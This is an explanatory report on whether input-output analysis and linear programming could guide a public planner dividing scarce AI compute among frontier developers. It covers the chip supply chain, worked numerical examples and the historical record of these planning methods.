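# Input-output and linear-programming planning as a precedent for dividing compute among AI developers

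## What would it mean to plan how compute is divided?

Input-output analysis and linear programming are mathematical methods for planning production. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the United States in the 1930s, Leonid Kantorovich devised linear programming in the Soviet Union in 1939, and governments on both sides of the Cold War later tried to plan with them. AI now poses a similar allocation problem. The few organisations that train the most capable AI models compete for the same scarce chips, and some researchers and officials want a public authority to influence who gets them.

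Compute is processing capacity for AI work. Engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or arithmetic operations. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as shorthand for computational resources, and Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes data centres and electricity as well as chips. The most important chips are accelerators, which are built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs.

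A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models near the limit of current capability. It uses compute for training runs, the computations that produce a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model responds), and for inference, running a trained model to answer requests or do work. It also uses a lot of compute on experiments that never become a product. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates trends in the AI industry.

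Under central allocation, one authority, the planner, decides how to divide a resource, whereas a market would sell it to whoever pays most. The planner could be a government or a consortium. The management of a large firm already plays this role internally. Google's executives, for example, divide the company's accelerators among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements.

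### From wafer to developer

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the world's accelerators but rely on a few other firms to make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, fabricates the logic chips, which do the arithmetic, on silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic chips. TSMC then mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before, by which time the designer must have bought the memory.

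Each of these stages is highly concentrated. TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced-node fabrication by the same estimate, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes CoWoS capacity as essentially under its control. Across all contract chipmaking, including older nodes, TSMC had 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026 and Samsung had 5.9%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). For high-bandwidth memory in the same quarter, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. Many steps in the AI chain have one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

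The scarcest component changed during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Packaging held up production in late 2024 and early 2025, then TSMC expanded its packaging capacity and memory became the bottleneck. All three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Advanced logic was easier to get, because the four big designers used only about 11% of it in 2024 and 2025; most of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. But advanced logic is becoming scarcer too. The next generation of accelerators needs TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and TrendForce reported that customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity at that node by mid-2026.

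Finished chips go mostly to large cloud companies. To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit is rough, since chips seldom perform as well as specified, but a planner would need a common measure like it. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad.

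The firms that own the chips are often not the ones that train frontier models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. Epoch AI estimated the compute at the disposal of five frontier developers in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
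| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's own chips, some rented |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its own data centres in Memphis |

The middle estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at around 16 million if chips take three months to install, and around 12 million if they take six. The five developers therefore used roughly two-fifths to half of the total. Smaller developers, image and video models, scientific models and the recommender systems behind social media feeds used much of the rest. A planner who dealt only with frontier developers would first have to decide how much to leave for everyone else.

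### Chips, computing time and data

A planner could divide chips at the factory, while they are still in production. The decision would take effect slowly, because months pass between wafer and shipment. It would also reach developers only indirectly, because TSMC sells wafers to Nvidia, which sells mostly to cloud companies. But Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, a planner who controlled only new production would have assigned two-thirds of the stock within a year.

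Dividing computing time on existing machines is faster, since no hardware has to move. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its rival Anthropic. The price, which included part of a second site, was up to $15 billion a year. A planner could order the same kind of transfer. Computing time cannot be stored, though, so any hour a chip sits idle until the planner decides is lost. The planner may also want to divide compute among uses as well as developers. Gan distinguishes serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer, which all compete for the same chips.

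Data differ from compute because an archive of text remains available to other developers after one has trained on it. A planner therefore has no stock of data to divide and can only grant or refuse permission to use things like licensed collections or records of users' conversations. Leontief's and Kantorovich's methods, in their ordinary form, treat an input as used up once a process has taken it, which suits wafers and chip-hours but not text. Data can still hold developers back, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, lists data shortages among the things that could limit further gains in capability. But the remedy for a shortage would be to widen access or produce new data, rather than to ration what exists.

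### Two ways of planning

Leontief, a Russian-born economist at Harvard, published his first tables of the American economy in 1936. He wanted to show how industries depend on each other, such as how much coal the steel mills buy and how much steel the coal mines buy. With such a table, a planner can work backwards from the goods people are to receive to how much every industry must produce. This shows whether a set of output targets is consistent, meaning that no industry needs more of an input than the others supply. For AI hardware, a planner could use the table to calculate the wafers, memory stacks and packaging needed for, say, a million accelerators, but not to decide who should get them.

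The plywood industry asked Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, how to get the most output from a mixed set of machines. The method he published in 1939 finds the best plan that the available resources allow, once someone has defined "best". It also assigns each scarce resource a value equal to how much more the plan could achieve with one extra unit of it. George Dantzig independently developed linear programming in the United States in the 1940s. Kantorovich and Tjalling Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel memorial prize in economics for their work on allocating resources. Applied to compute, the method would take a fixed number of chip-hours and a list of developers' projects and return the division that scores highest on the planner's chosen measure.

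A sensible plan for compute would need to set targets that can all be met together and also choose well among projects. Targets for accelerators can't be met without enough memory, and a consistent plan may still give the chips to the wrong projects.

### Why anyone would plan compute

Shortage is the most obvious reason to plan how compute is divided, but it is a weak one by itself, because prices can ration a scarce good without a planner. Prices already do some of this rationing. Epoch AI noted that the hourly cost of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and accelerator designers who wanted more advanced logic could outbid other buyers. But AI firms already take nearly all of the memory supply, so higher bids mostly move memory from one AI firm to another until manufacturers build new production lines. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's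 new lines.

The sellers are also few enough to choose among their customers. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), a report in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, described TSMC adjusting its allocation of advanced capacity as major customers' orders changed, with Amazon's chip-design arm among those gaining. Private firms thus already do some central allocation of AI hardware, for commercial reasons.

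Competition for shares of compute may intensify. The leading developers have so far been able to grow faster than the industry by taking over compute that others were using. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They reach about 80% within five years. Well before then, one developer's gain would come largely at the expense of another.

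Governments have their own reasons to intervene, because they regard accelerators as strategic goods. At the end of 2024 the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, which had been a major buyer, and American designers soon took nearly all of the supply. Belfield proposes using access to chips as an incentive at home too. A company that refused oversight would be unable to accumulate enough of the newest chips for a frontier training run, and the United States and its allies might eventually carry out such runs in a joint public-private project. Such a project would need an internal plan for its compute.

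A more recent argument concerns the speed of AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research, the use of AI systems to build their successors. IFP found the term vague and suggested a definition. Officials would specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, and developers that crossed a set threshold would have incentives to shift compute and staff towards serving customers, new applications or safety work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further and names minimum shares of compute for particular uses. These schemes differ a good deal from Soviet planning, and IFP's relies on incentives rather than orders. But like Kantorovich's work, they concern which division of a fixed resource best serves a stated purpose.

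### What the comparison depends on

Very few texts directly connect economic planning with dividing compute among AI developers. McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, reviews Kantorovich's mathematics in detail, but for an imagined economy in which no human takes part in production. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) reports a simulation in which a planner solves a Leontief system from imperfect information about demand, alongside a market of firms that adjust their prices. The simulated sectors are those of a general economy and do not include frontier developers. Most of the comparison must therefore combine the literature on economic planning with separate studies of AI development.

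Much turns on whether conditions that planners took for granted also hold for AI:

- Known recipes. The planner must know how much of each input goes into a unit of output. Even for accelerators, outsiders like Epoch AI have to estimate this from public specifications and analysts' figures, because the companies do not disclose their yields.
- Fixed proportions. Within any one recipe the inputs go together in set amounts. If a developer can make up for missing chips with better data or cleverer methods, the planner has to know of that alternative and enter it as a recipe of its own.
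- Constant returns to scale. Doubling every input doubles the output, so that a project with half the compute delivers half the result.
- An agreed objective. Leontief's method starts from a list of wanted final goods, and Kantorovich's needs a single quantity to maximise. Someone has to supply them, and developers, governments and the public may want different things from AI.
- Truthful reports. Most of the planner's figures come from the organisations that will receive the compute, and each of them gets more by overstating what it needs.

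## Does an input-output table describe how AI chips are made?

An input-output table has one row and one column for every industry, and each entry is the amount that the row's industry sold to the column's industry in a given period. Dividing a column by that industry's total output gives its technical coefficients, the amounts of each input per unit of output, so a column of coefficients is in effect a recipe. Christ (1955), in *A Review of Input-Output Analysis*, separated the table from the analysis built on it. The table only describes what happened, while the analysis assumes that the recipes will stay the same when outputs change. Whether that assumption holds for AI chips depends on how long an accelerator's recipe lasts.

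### Leontief's equations

Let x be the list of total outputs, one for each good, and let d be final demand, the goods that leave the production system for their users. Let A be the square table of technical coefficients, in which the entry in row i and column j is the amount of good i that goes into one unit of good j. Total output has to cover what industries use up and what final users receive:

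x = Ax + d

Moving Ax to the left gives (I − A)x = d, where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1 in matrix algebra. The solution is

x = (I − A)⁻¹d

Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. Each entry is the total output of one good needed to deliver one unit of another good to final demand. Once planners have computed the inverse, they can multiply it by any new list of final demands to get the total outputs required. Soviet planners' material balances, by contrast, compared sources with uses one good at a time.

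The inverse also equals the sum I + A + A² + A³ + …, provided the terms shrink towards zero. The first term stands for the final goods, A for their direct inputs, A² for the inputs to those inputs, and so on back through the supply chain.

Some tables describe an economy that cannot work. If it took more than a tonne of steel to make a tonne of steel, counting the steel used in the coal mines and the machines, no level of production would leave any steel over. In 1949 David Hawkins and Herbert Simon gave the general condition for a workable table, which is that every top-left square block of I − A, from a single entry up to the whole matrix, must have a positive determinant. For a table without negative entries, this is equivalent to the largest eigenvalue of A being below 1. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* builds its artificial economies to meet this requirement,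 with a largest eigenvalue of about 0.55. Tables in money can be checked more quickly, because the series converges if every industry's inputs from other industries cost less than a dollar per dollar of output.

### One hundred accelerators

Consider an economy with only two goods, accelerators and stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Final demand is 100 accelerators. Each one needs 8 stacks, and chip designers keep 2% of all accelerators to run their design software. These numbers are illustrative. The table of coefficients is:

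| Input | Per accelerator | Per memory stack |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.02 | 0 |
| Memory stacks | 8 | 0 |

Calling the output of accelerators x₁ and the output of stacks x₂, the equations are x₁ = 0.02x₁ + 100 and x₂ = 8x₁. So x₁ = 100/0.98 = 102.04, and x₂ = 8 × 102.04 = 816.3. The series reaches the same totals in a few rounds:

| Round | Accelerators | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Final demand | 100 | 0 |
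| Inputs to the final goods | 2 | 800 |
| Inputs to those inputs | 0.04 | 16 |
| One round further back | 0.0008 | 0.32 |
| All rounds | 102.04 | 816.3 |

This economy passes the Hawkins-Simon test, since both determinants are 0.98. The money check does not apply because the column mixes chips with stacks. The economy could fail if the memory makers also used up accelerators. If they used b accelerators per stack, the determinant of the whole matrix would be 0.98 − 8b, and final users could get accelerators only if b were below 0.1225, or roughly one accelerator for every eight stacks.

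If the next generation of accelerators needs 12 stacks each, the same 816.3 stacks are enough for only 68.0 accelerators. After the designers keep their 2%, 66.7 are left for final users. A planner still using the old coefficient would promise 100 and deliver two-thirds of that. Delivering 100 would take 1,224.5 stacks.

The example also suggests that Leontief's inverse adds little to a simple parts list in this industry. Multiplying 100 accelerators by 8 memory stacks each gives 800 stacks, within about 2% of the correct figure. The inverse matters most where industries supply each other in loops, as coal and steel do, whereas making memory for accelerators uses few accelerators. A table that included the construction of factories and power stations would have more loops, and so would an economy in which AI systems did much of the work of making chips.

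### The recipe of a real accelerator

Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese accelerator, comes close to the example. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that China had obtained 13 million memory stacks from abroad, enough for 1.6 million of these chips at about eight stacks each. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce around 2 million stacks in 2026, which they estimated was enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. The published numbers are only approximate, since 2 million stacks would cover 250,000 chips at eight each, but fewer than seven each for 300,000.

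They also estimated that Chinese factories could supply enough logic chips in 2026 for more than 5 million 910Cs. When inputs combine in fixed proportions, the scarcest one limits output, so most of that logic capacity would have been useless without more memory. Patel and colleagues expected the same shortage to reduce Huawei's 2025 output of all Ascend chips by about a third, from a potential 1,175,000 to 805,000. Memory had become the bottleneck outside China, too. An input-output table cannot identify the bottleneck by itself because it lists input requirements but not capacities. To find the bottleneck, the planner has to divide the available supply of each input by its coefficient and look for the smallest result.

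Once a company has settled a chip's design, it has little freedom to vary the number of stacks. Patel and colleagues considered whether Chinese designers could use slower types of memory instead, and judged these unsuitable for leading language models or for large-scale inference. A chip with slower memory would be a different product anyway.

New designs change the recipe in steps. Nvidia's H100 has one large logic chip and five working memory stacks, and draws up to 700 watts. The next-generation B200 has two logic chips and eight stacks, so it needs a larger package, and it draws about 1,000 watts. AMD went from eight stacks in its MI355X of 2025 to twelve in the MI455X it announced for 2026, the same step as in the worked example. The recipe can also change within a generation. Nvidia's H200 uses the same logic chip as the H100 but has six stacks. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators keep the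 eight stacks of their predecessors but use a newer type of memory, HBM4, so a planner would need a separate row for it.

The amount of silicon needed per working chip is less fixed, because it depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Patel and colleagues expected yields at SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer of Huawei's logic chips, to improve as its process matured. A planner could therefore treat stacks per accelerator as fixed for the life of a design, but would have to keep revising wafers per accelerator.

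A table that groups several products together can change even when the way each product is made does not. Miller and Blair give the example of a food industry that mostly makes tomato soup one year and chocolate bars in another, so its purchases shift from tin cans to paper. Similarly, most of the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, but Patel and colleagues expected 910Cs, which join two logic chips, to make up about four-fifths of shipments in 2025. That shift would raise the average inputs per Ascend chip although neither design had changed. A planner can avoid this problem by giving each product its own column, which is practical for a few dozen accelerators but not for an entire economy.

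Prices cause similar confusion in tables that record money. In an example from Miller and Blair, an industry's purchases of one input rise from $40 to $160 while its output rises from $1,000 to $2,000, so the coefficient doubles from 0.04 to 0.08. But if the input's price has also doubled, the industry is using as much of it per dollar of output as before. A memory shortage that raised prices would make accelerators look more memory-intensive in such a table, even if the number of stacks per chip had not changed. A planner checking whether a production target is feasible would do better to count stacks and wafers.

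Leontief's basic model makes further assumptions, which Christ set out. It assumes only one recipe per product and constant returns to scale. Making twice as many accelerators of a given design takes twice as many stacks, but the design cost stays the same. It also excludes joint products, although one wafer often yields chips of different quality that the designer sells as different models. The static version considers only current production, but Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 relied on stockpiles of more than 2.9 million logic chips from TSMC and of memory that Samsung had rushed to China before American controls took effect. A planner who ignored these stocks would have badly underestimated what Huawei could make in 2025 and might have overestimated what it could make afterwards.

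Paul Samuelson proved that fixed recipes can arise even where manufacturers are free to substitute one input for another. If an economy has constant returns, no joint products and only one scarce resource that nobody can produce, the most efficient recipe for each good is the one that uses the least of that resource, whatever the final demand. Christ thought the theorem too unrealistic to help, since real economies have several scarce resources. AI hardware production also has several, because nobody can add much memory, packaging or advanced-logic capacity within a few months. The design that uses the least memory may therefore not be the one that uses the least logic capacity.

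### How well fixed recipes predicted American output

Economists began testing fixed coefficients soon after the first American tables appeared. In the standard test, they applied one year's coefficients to another year's final demand and compared the calculated outputs with what industries actually produced. They also ran simpler methods for comparison. The "final-demand blowup" assumes that an industry's total output grows in proportion to final demand for its own product, and the "GNP blowup" assumes that every industry grows at the same rate as gross national product. Neither method requires data on what industries buy from each other.

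In his own test, Leontief used 1939 coefficients for 13 industries to estimate outputs in 1919 and 1929, with standard errors of $0.38 billion and $0.24 billion in 1939 prices. The two simple methods had errors of $1.36 billion to $2.02 billion. But Leontief did not publish the 13-industry table, and when C. Diran Bodenhorn checked a published nine-industry version, he found an error of around $1.6 billion for 1929, no better than the simple methods.

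Marvin Hoffenberg of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began a larger test but never finished it, and Christ worked out the results from his files. Hoffenberg used the 1939 table to estimate the output of 25 industries in five years between 1929 and 1937. The input-output estimates were wrong by 12% on average, against 14% for the final-demand blowup and 21% for the GNP blowup. For 1935 and 1937, the years closest to 1939, the errors fell to 6%, 7% and 10%. The coefficients were more accurate over short periods, but gave only a slight advantage over the final-demand blowup, which ignored them. Most estimates for 1929 to 1935 were too high, which Christ took as a sign that industries had come to use more intermediate goods by 1939.

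A harder test is to forecast a future year. In 1947 economists at the Bureau published projections of American output in 1950, based on the 1939 table with a few adjustments, such as a 25% cut in the coal that railways used per unit of transport. Barnett (1954), in *Specific Industry Output Projections*, compared these projections with actual output and with the results of three simpler methods. One was a regression that extended each industry's past relationship with gross national product and time.

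| Method | Hoffenberg, 1929–37 | Barnett, 1950, weighted by industry size | Barnett, 1950, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output | 12% | 29–30% | 32–35% |
| Final-demand blowup | 14% | 32–34% | 34–39% |
| GNP blowup | 21% | 34–36% | 50% |
| Regression | not tested | 14–22% | 30–42% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because Barnett expressed errors as percentages of output in 1939, when most industries were much smaller than in 1950. His input-output figures also include mistakes in forecasting final demand. The Bureau's economists had meant to show what full employment would require, rather than to predict 1950. Still, the blowup of final demand used the same demand forecasts and did almost as well, so the input-output table had contributed little to accuracy.

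In his comment on Christ's review, Milton Friedman criticized the input-output method because tests showed no consistent advantage over much cheaper methods. He did not object to assuming fixed coefficients, since a simple assumption can still predict well even when real coefficients vary. But he considered it a retreat to correct the coefficients before each forecast, because the attraction of the method was that it might make such corrections unnecessary. Philip Ritz, of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, replied that the 1939 table was preliminary and highly condensed, and that the ease of inserting better coefficients was one of the method's strengths. For AI chips, Ritz's argument is stronger, because a planner who learns that the next accelerator has twelve stacks can and should change one number.

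Later work found more stability in the totals. Anne Carter's *Structural Change in the American Economy* (1970), whose results Miller and Blair summarise, calculated how much intermediate output the final demand of 1961 would have required with the recipes of earlier years. The actual figure was $334.2 billion in 1947 prices. The 1939 recipes, by then 22 years old, gave $324.3 billion, 3.0% too low. Those of 1947 and 1958 gave $336.3 billion and $336.9 billion, less than 1% too high. Individual inputs had changed a good deal, but such changes partly cancel out in a national total. Between 1947 and 1958, for example, most industries came to use less iron and steel and more aluminium per unit of output.

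The errors do not cancel for the producer of a single input. In Washington State, the 1963 coefficients overestimated total output in 1967 by only 2.3%, compared with 3.1% for the final-demand blowup, but their estimate for the worst industry was 77% too high. A planner of AI hardware needs accurate estimates for individual inputs, since having enough silicon and packaging is no help if memory is short.

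Fast-growing industries are also hard to describe with an input-output table. Feldman, McClain and Palmer (1987), in *Sources of Structural Change in the United States, 1963-78*, divided the growth or decline of 400 industries into a part due to changing final demand and a part due to changing coefficients. Demand accounted for most of the change in nearly 80% of the industries, but those that grew or shrank fastest were among the ones where changing coefficients mattered most. AI accelerators would probably belong in that group.

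Carter had written earlier, in *Capital Coefficients as Economic Parameters*, that economists generally settled the dispute over fixed and variable coefficients "by faith rather than fact". She held that the importance of substitution depends on the model and the period it covers. For accelerators, the relevant period is the life of a design, and national statistics are published far too slowly for that. The American input-output table for 2002 did not become generally available until 2007, by which time an accelerator maker would have replaced its products at least once.

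A planner also could not rely on projecting past changes forward. In early studies of the Netherlands and Britain, extending the trend in each coefficient gave worse forecasts than using the latest table unchanged. In the 1960s, William Miernyk, an American regional economist, suggested the better approach of surveying only the most advanced firms, on the theory that their methods would soon be typical. This approach suits accelerators well because designers announce their products before selling them and have to order memory months ahead, so a planner can often obtain the next input recipe before it comes into use.

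### From chips to the developers that use them

The same accounts could extend beyond the factory, with rows and columns added for the designers that sell accelerators, the cloud companies that buy them, the developers that rent computing time, and the businesses that use the models. Trade economists already use input-output tables to trace how a tariff on steel affects the industries that buy it. Officials could similarly use accounts of compute to estimate how a restriction on chip exports would affect cloud prices, training runs and sales of AI services. Current estimates mostly compare how much compute each country has and leave out how companies would respond.

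The main objection is that nobody has the data. Outsiders know little about which companies rent which chips, how many they rent, or from which cloud providers, and they know least about China. Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. There is almost no evidence on substitution, such as how many buyers would switch to another make of chip if the price of their usual one rose by 10%. Without that evidence, an input-output model has to assume that no one switches, which is especially doubtful when the model is used to study a large restriction.

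The objection is weaker at the beginning of the supply chain. Public specifications give the number of memory stacks in an accelerator, and market research firms track sales of memory and wafers. Epoch AI publishes estimates of component use, chip sales and ownership. These sources are enough for a rough table of how much memory, packaging and logic each designer uses, though the data on yields remain weak.

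Further along, the figures are much less precise. The top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's compute, for example, is 75% above the bottom. The arrangements also change faster than any statistical agency could record them. One contract, for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, gave Anthropic additional compute equal to a quarter of what it had used the previous December.

When statisticians know a table's totals, they can fill gaps in it with the RAS method, which scales the rows and columns of an old table in turn until they add up to the new totals. Miller and Blair try it on an invented economy with three industries. The individual coefficients are wrong by 64% on average, yet for one sample of final demand the outputs calculated from them are all within 5% of the truth. That is accurate enough for estimating how much each industry must produce. It would be of little use for dividing compute, because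 the planner needs the individual entries, which show how much each developer gets from each supplier. The method also requires a complete table from an earlier year, which does not exist for compute.

A government could order cloud companies to disclose their contracts, and would then know more about rentals than any outside researcher. Substitution would still be a problem, because a contract doesn't show what a developer would have done with half the chips it rented.

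## How would a linear program divide compute among developers?

Leontief's basic model allows one recipe per product and starts from a given list of final goods, so it can't be used to choose between two developers who want the same chips. A linear program removes both restrictions. The planner lists every project that could use the resources and gives each one a yield, the amount one unit of the project adds to the objective.

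### From plywood to the Pentagon

In 1937 engineers from the Soviet Plywood Trust asked Kantorovich how to divide five kinds of wood among eight peeling machines. Each machine peeled each kind at its own rate, and the engineers wanted as much peeled wood as possible in fixed proportions. *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich 1960), the English translation of his 1939 monograph, estimates that the standard methods of calculus would require solving about a billion sets of equations. Kantorovich avoided this by giving each kind of wood a "resolving multiplier", a number that works like a price.

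Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, explains the procedure with two machines that peel two kinds of wood, A and B, which are needed in equal amounts. The first machine can peel 10 units of either kind. The second can peel 20 of A or 40 of B. Suppose the planner starts with a price of 5 for A and 3 for B, and each machine peels whichever kind earns more. The first machine peels 10 units of A and the second peels 40 of B, which leaves too little A. The planner therefore raises A's price to 6, where the second machine earns 120 from either kind and can divide its time between them. With half its time on each, it peels 10 units of A and 20 of B. Together with the first machine's 10 units of A, that gives the factory 20 of each, the largest equal amounts it can make.

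For the real plywood problem, the method produced 4.8% more than having every machine peel all five kinds of wood in the required proportions. Kantorovich explained that the gain was small because the machines' relative speeds were nearly the same for every kind of wood. In an invented example with more varied machines, output rose from 77 complete sets of parts to 86. Likewise, reassigning Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs among developers would gain most where one developer's software runs much better on one type of chip and another developer's does not.

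Dantzig (1981) recalled in *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming* that colleagues at the US Air Force challenged him in 1946 to mechanise the planning of deployment, training and supplies. He began with Leontief's model, then extended it to change over time and to include alternative ways of producing the same thing. At first the model had no objective. Planners chose among the countless feasible plans by following their superiors' ground rules, because nobody could compare all the possibilities. Even 70 men can be assigned to 70 jobs in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

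In mid-1947 Dantzig replaced the ground rules with an explicit objective, and that summer he proposed the simplex method for finding the best plan. It starts at one corner of the set of feasible plans and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. Kantorovich's monograph became known in the West only around 1959. Van de Panne and Rahnama conclude in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* that his procedure is equivalent to the simplex method with a special rule for choosing the next step. Gardner does not count it as a complete algorithm, because Kantorovich left it unclear which multipliers to change when there are many goods.

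### The program and its dual

Let x be the list of project sizes, c the yield of one unit of each project, and b the available amount of each resource. The table A now has one row for each resource and one column for each project. Each column is still a recipe, but the table need not be square, because many projects can compete for a few resources. The planner's problem is

maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0

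In words, the planner chooses project sizes that make the total yield as high as possible without exceeding any resource limit. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, which looks for a list of resource prices p:

minimise b·p subject to Aᵀp ≥ c and p ≥ 0

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The prices must be high enough that no project yields more than its resources cost. The solution to the dual is the set of such prices that gives the available resources the lowest total value.

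Any prices that meet these conditions set a ceiling on what the planner can achieve. Each project yields at most the cost of its resources, and the projects together cannot use more than the whole stock, so

c·x ≤ p·Ax ≤ b·p

By the duality theorem, if a best plan exists, its yield equals the lowest value that the dual can put on the stock. The mathematician John von Neumann outlined this result to Dantzig in October 1947, and Dantzig wrote up a proof three months later. The prices that solve the dual are the shadow prices, and each normally equals the extra yield from one more unit of its resource. If the best plan leaves some of a resource unused, that resource has a shadow price of zero. A project gets nothing if it would yield less than its resources are worth at these prices.

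### Two projects, 100 units of compute

Suppose two developers each offer the planner one project. The yields are in points on whatever scale the planner has chosen.

| | Project X | Project Y | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield per unit | 3 | 2 | |
| Compute per unit | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Power per unit | 1 | 1 | 60 |

The planner maximises 3X + 2Y, subject to 2X + Y ≤ 100 for compute and X + Y ≤ 60 for power. Apart from doing nothing, the feasible plans have three corners:

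| Plan | Compute used | Power used | Total yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| X = 40, Y = 20 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| X = 50, Y = 0 | 100 | 50 | 150 |

The best plan is X = 40 and Y = 20. Adding the two limits together proves that no plan can yield more. The left sides sum to 3X + 2Y, which is the total yield, and the right sides sum to 160, which this plan reaches. Each limit has a weight of 1 in this sum, and these weights are the shadow prices. They satisfy the dual's conditions because the resources used by a unit of X are worth 2 + 1 = 3 at these prices, and those used by a unit of Y are worth 1 + 1 = 2, which match the yields per unit.

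With 101 units of compute, the equations 2X + Y = 101 and X + Y = 60 give X = 41 and Y = 19. The total is 123 + 38 = 161, so the extra unit of compute adds 1. But Y's developer gets less than before, because the only way to use the new compute is to move a unit of power from Y to X. Adding a unit of power instead of compute would also add 1 to the total, with X = 39 and Y = 22.

Shadow prices hold only within limits. If power stays at 60 units, they change with the amount of compute as follows:

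| Compute available | Best plan | Shadow price of compute | Shadow price of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Y only | 2 | 0 |
| 60 to 120 | Both projects | 1 | 1 |
| Above 120 | X only | 0 | 3 |

A planner who used the shadow price of 1 to estimate the effect of doubling compute from 100 to 200 would expect a total of 260. The actual total would be 180, because power would run out before all the compute could be used.

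### Why a slightly less valuable project can get nothing

If Y's yield falls to 1.6 points per unit and everything else stays the same, the mixed plan is worth 152 points and still beats the 150 from X alone. At 1.5 the two plans tie. At 1.4 the mixed plan is worth 148, so the planner gives X all the compute and Y's developer falls from 20 units to zero. Letting Y keep its share would have lowered the total by only 2 points, or 1.3%.

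The plan can also fail to respond to large changes. Y's yield could rise from 1.55 to 2.95 without its developer receiving any more compute. If the yield rose above 3, the planner would give Y all 60 units of power and X nothing.

Both results follow from the geometry. The resource limits are straight lines, so the feasible plans form a polygon. Plans with equal total yield also lie along a straight line, and the planner pushes that line outwards to the last point where it touches the polygon, which is a corner. A change in a project's yield tilts the line. The same corner stays best until the line tilts past parallel to an edge, when the plan jumps to the corner at the other end of that edge.

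Unless there are ties, a corner plan includes no more projects than there are binding limits. If compute were the only scarce resource, a single project would therefore get all of it. If the planner valued one developer's work at 0.99 points per chip-hour and a rival's at 1.00, the first developer would get nothing as long as the rival could use the whole supply. No planner could estimate the value of AI research that precisely, so small errors in judgment would determine who could train models at all.

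Kantorovich argued that planners can choose well with rough data if they are making many choices. Someone who picks the larger of two eggs may pick a rotten one, he wrote, but someone who picks the 500 largest from a box of 1,000 will almost certainly do well overall. His argument works for a ministry choosing among hundreds of construction projects. It is weaker for dividing compute among five frontier developers, because errors in the data are less likely to average out across so few.

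Planners can make the jumps smaller by describing projects more realistically. Suppose Y's first 10 units yield 2 points each and further units yield 1.4. The best plan is then 45 units of X and 10 of Y, for a total of 155 points. At an early talk by Dantzig, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. Von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that people should use the method only where its axioms hold. Dantzig later conceded Hotelling's point but noted that linear inequalities can approximate most of the nonlinear relations planners meet in practice.

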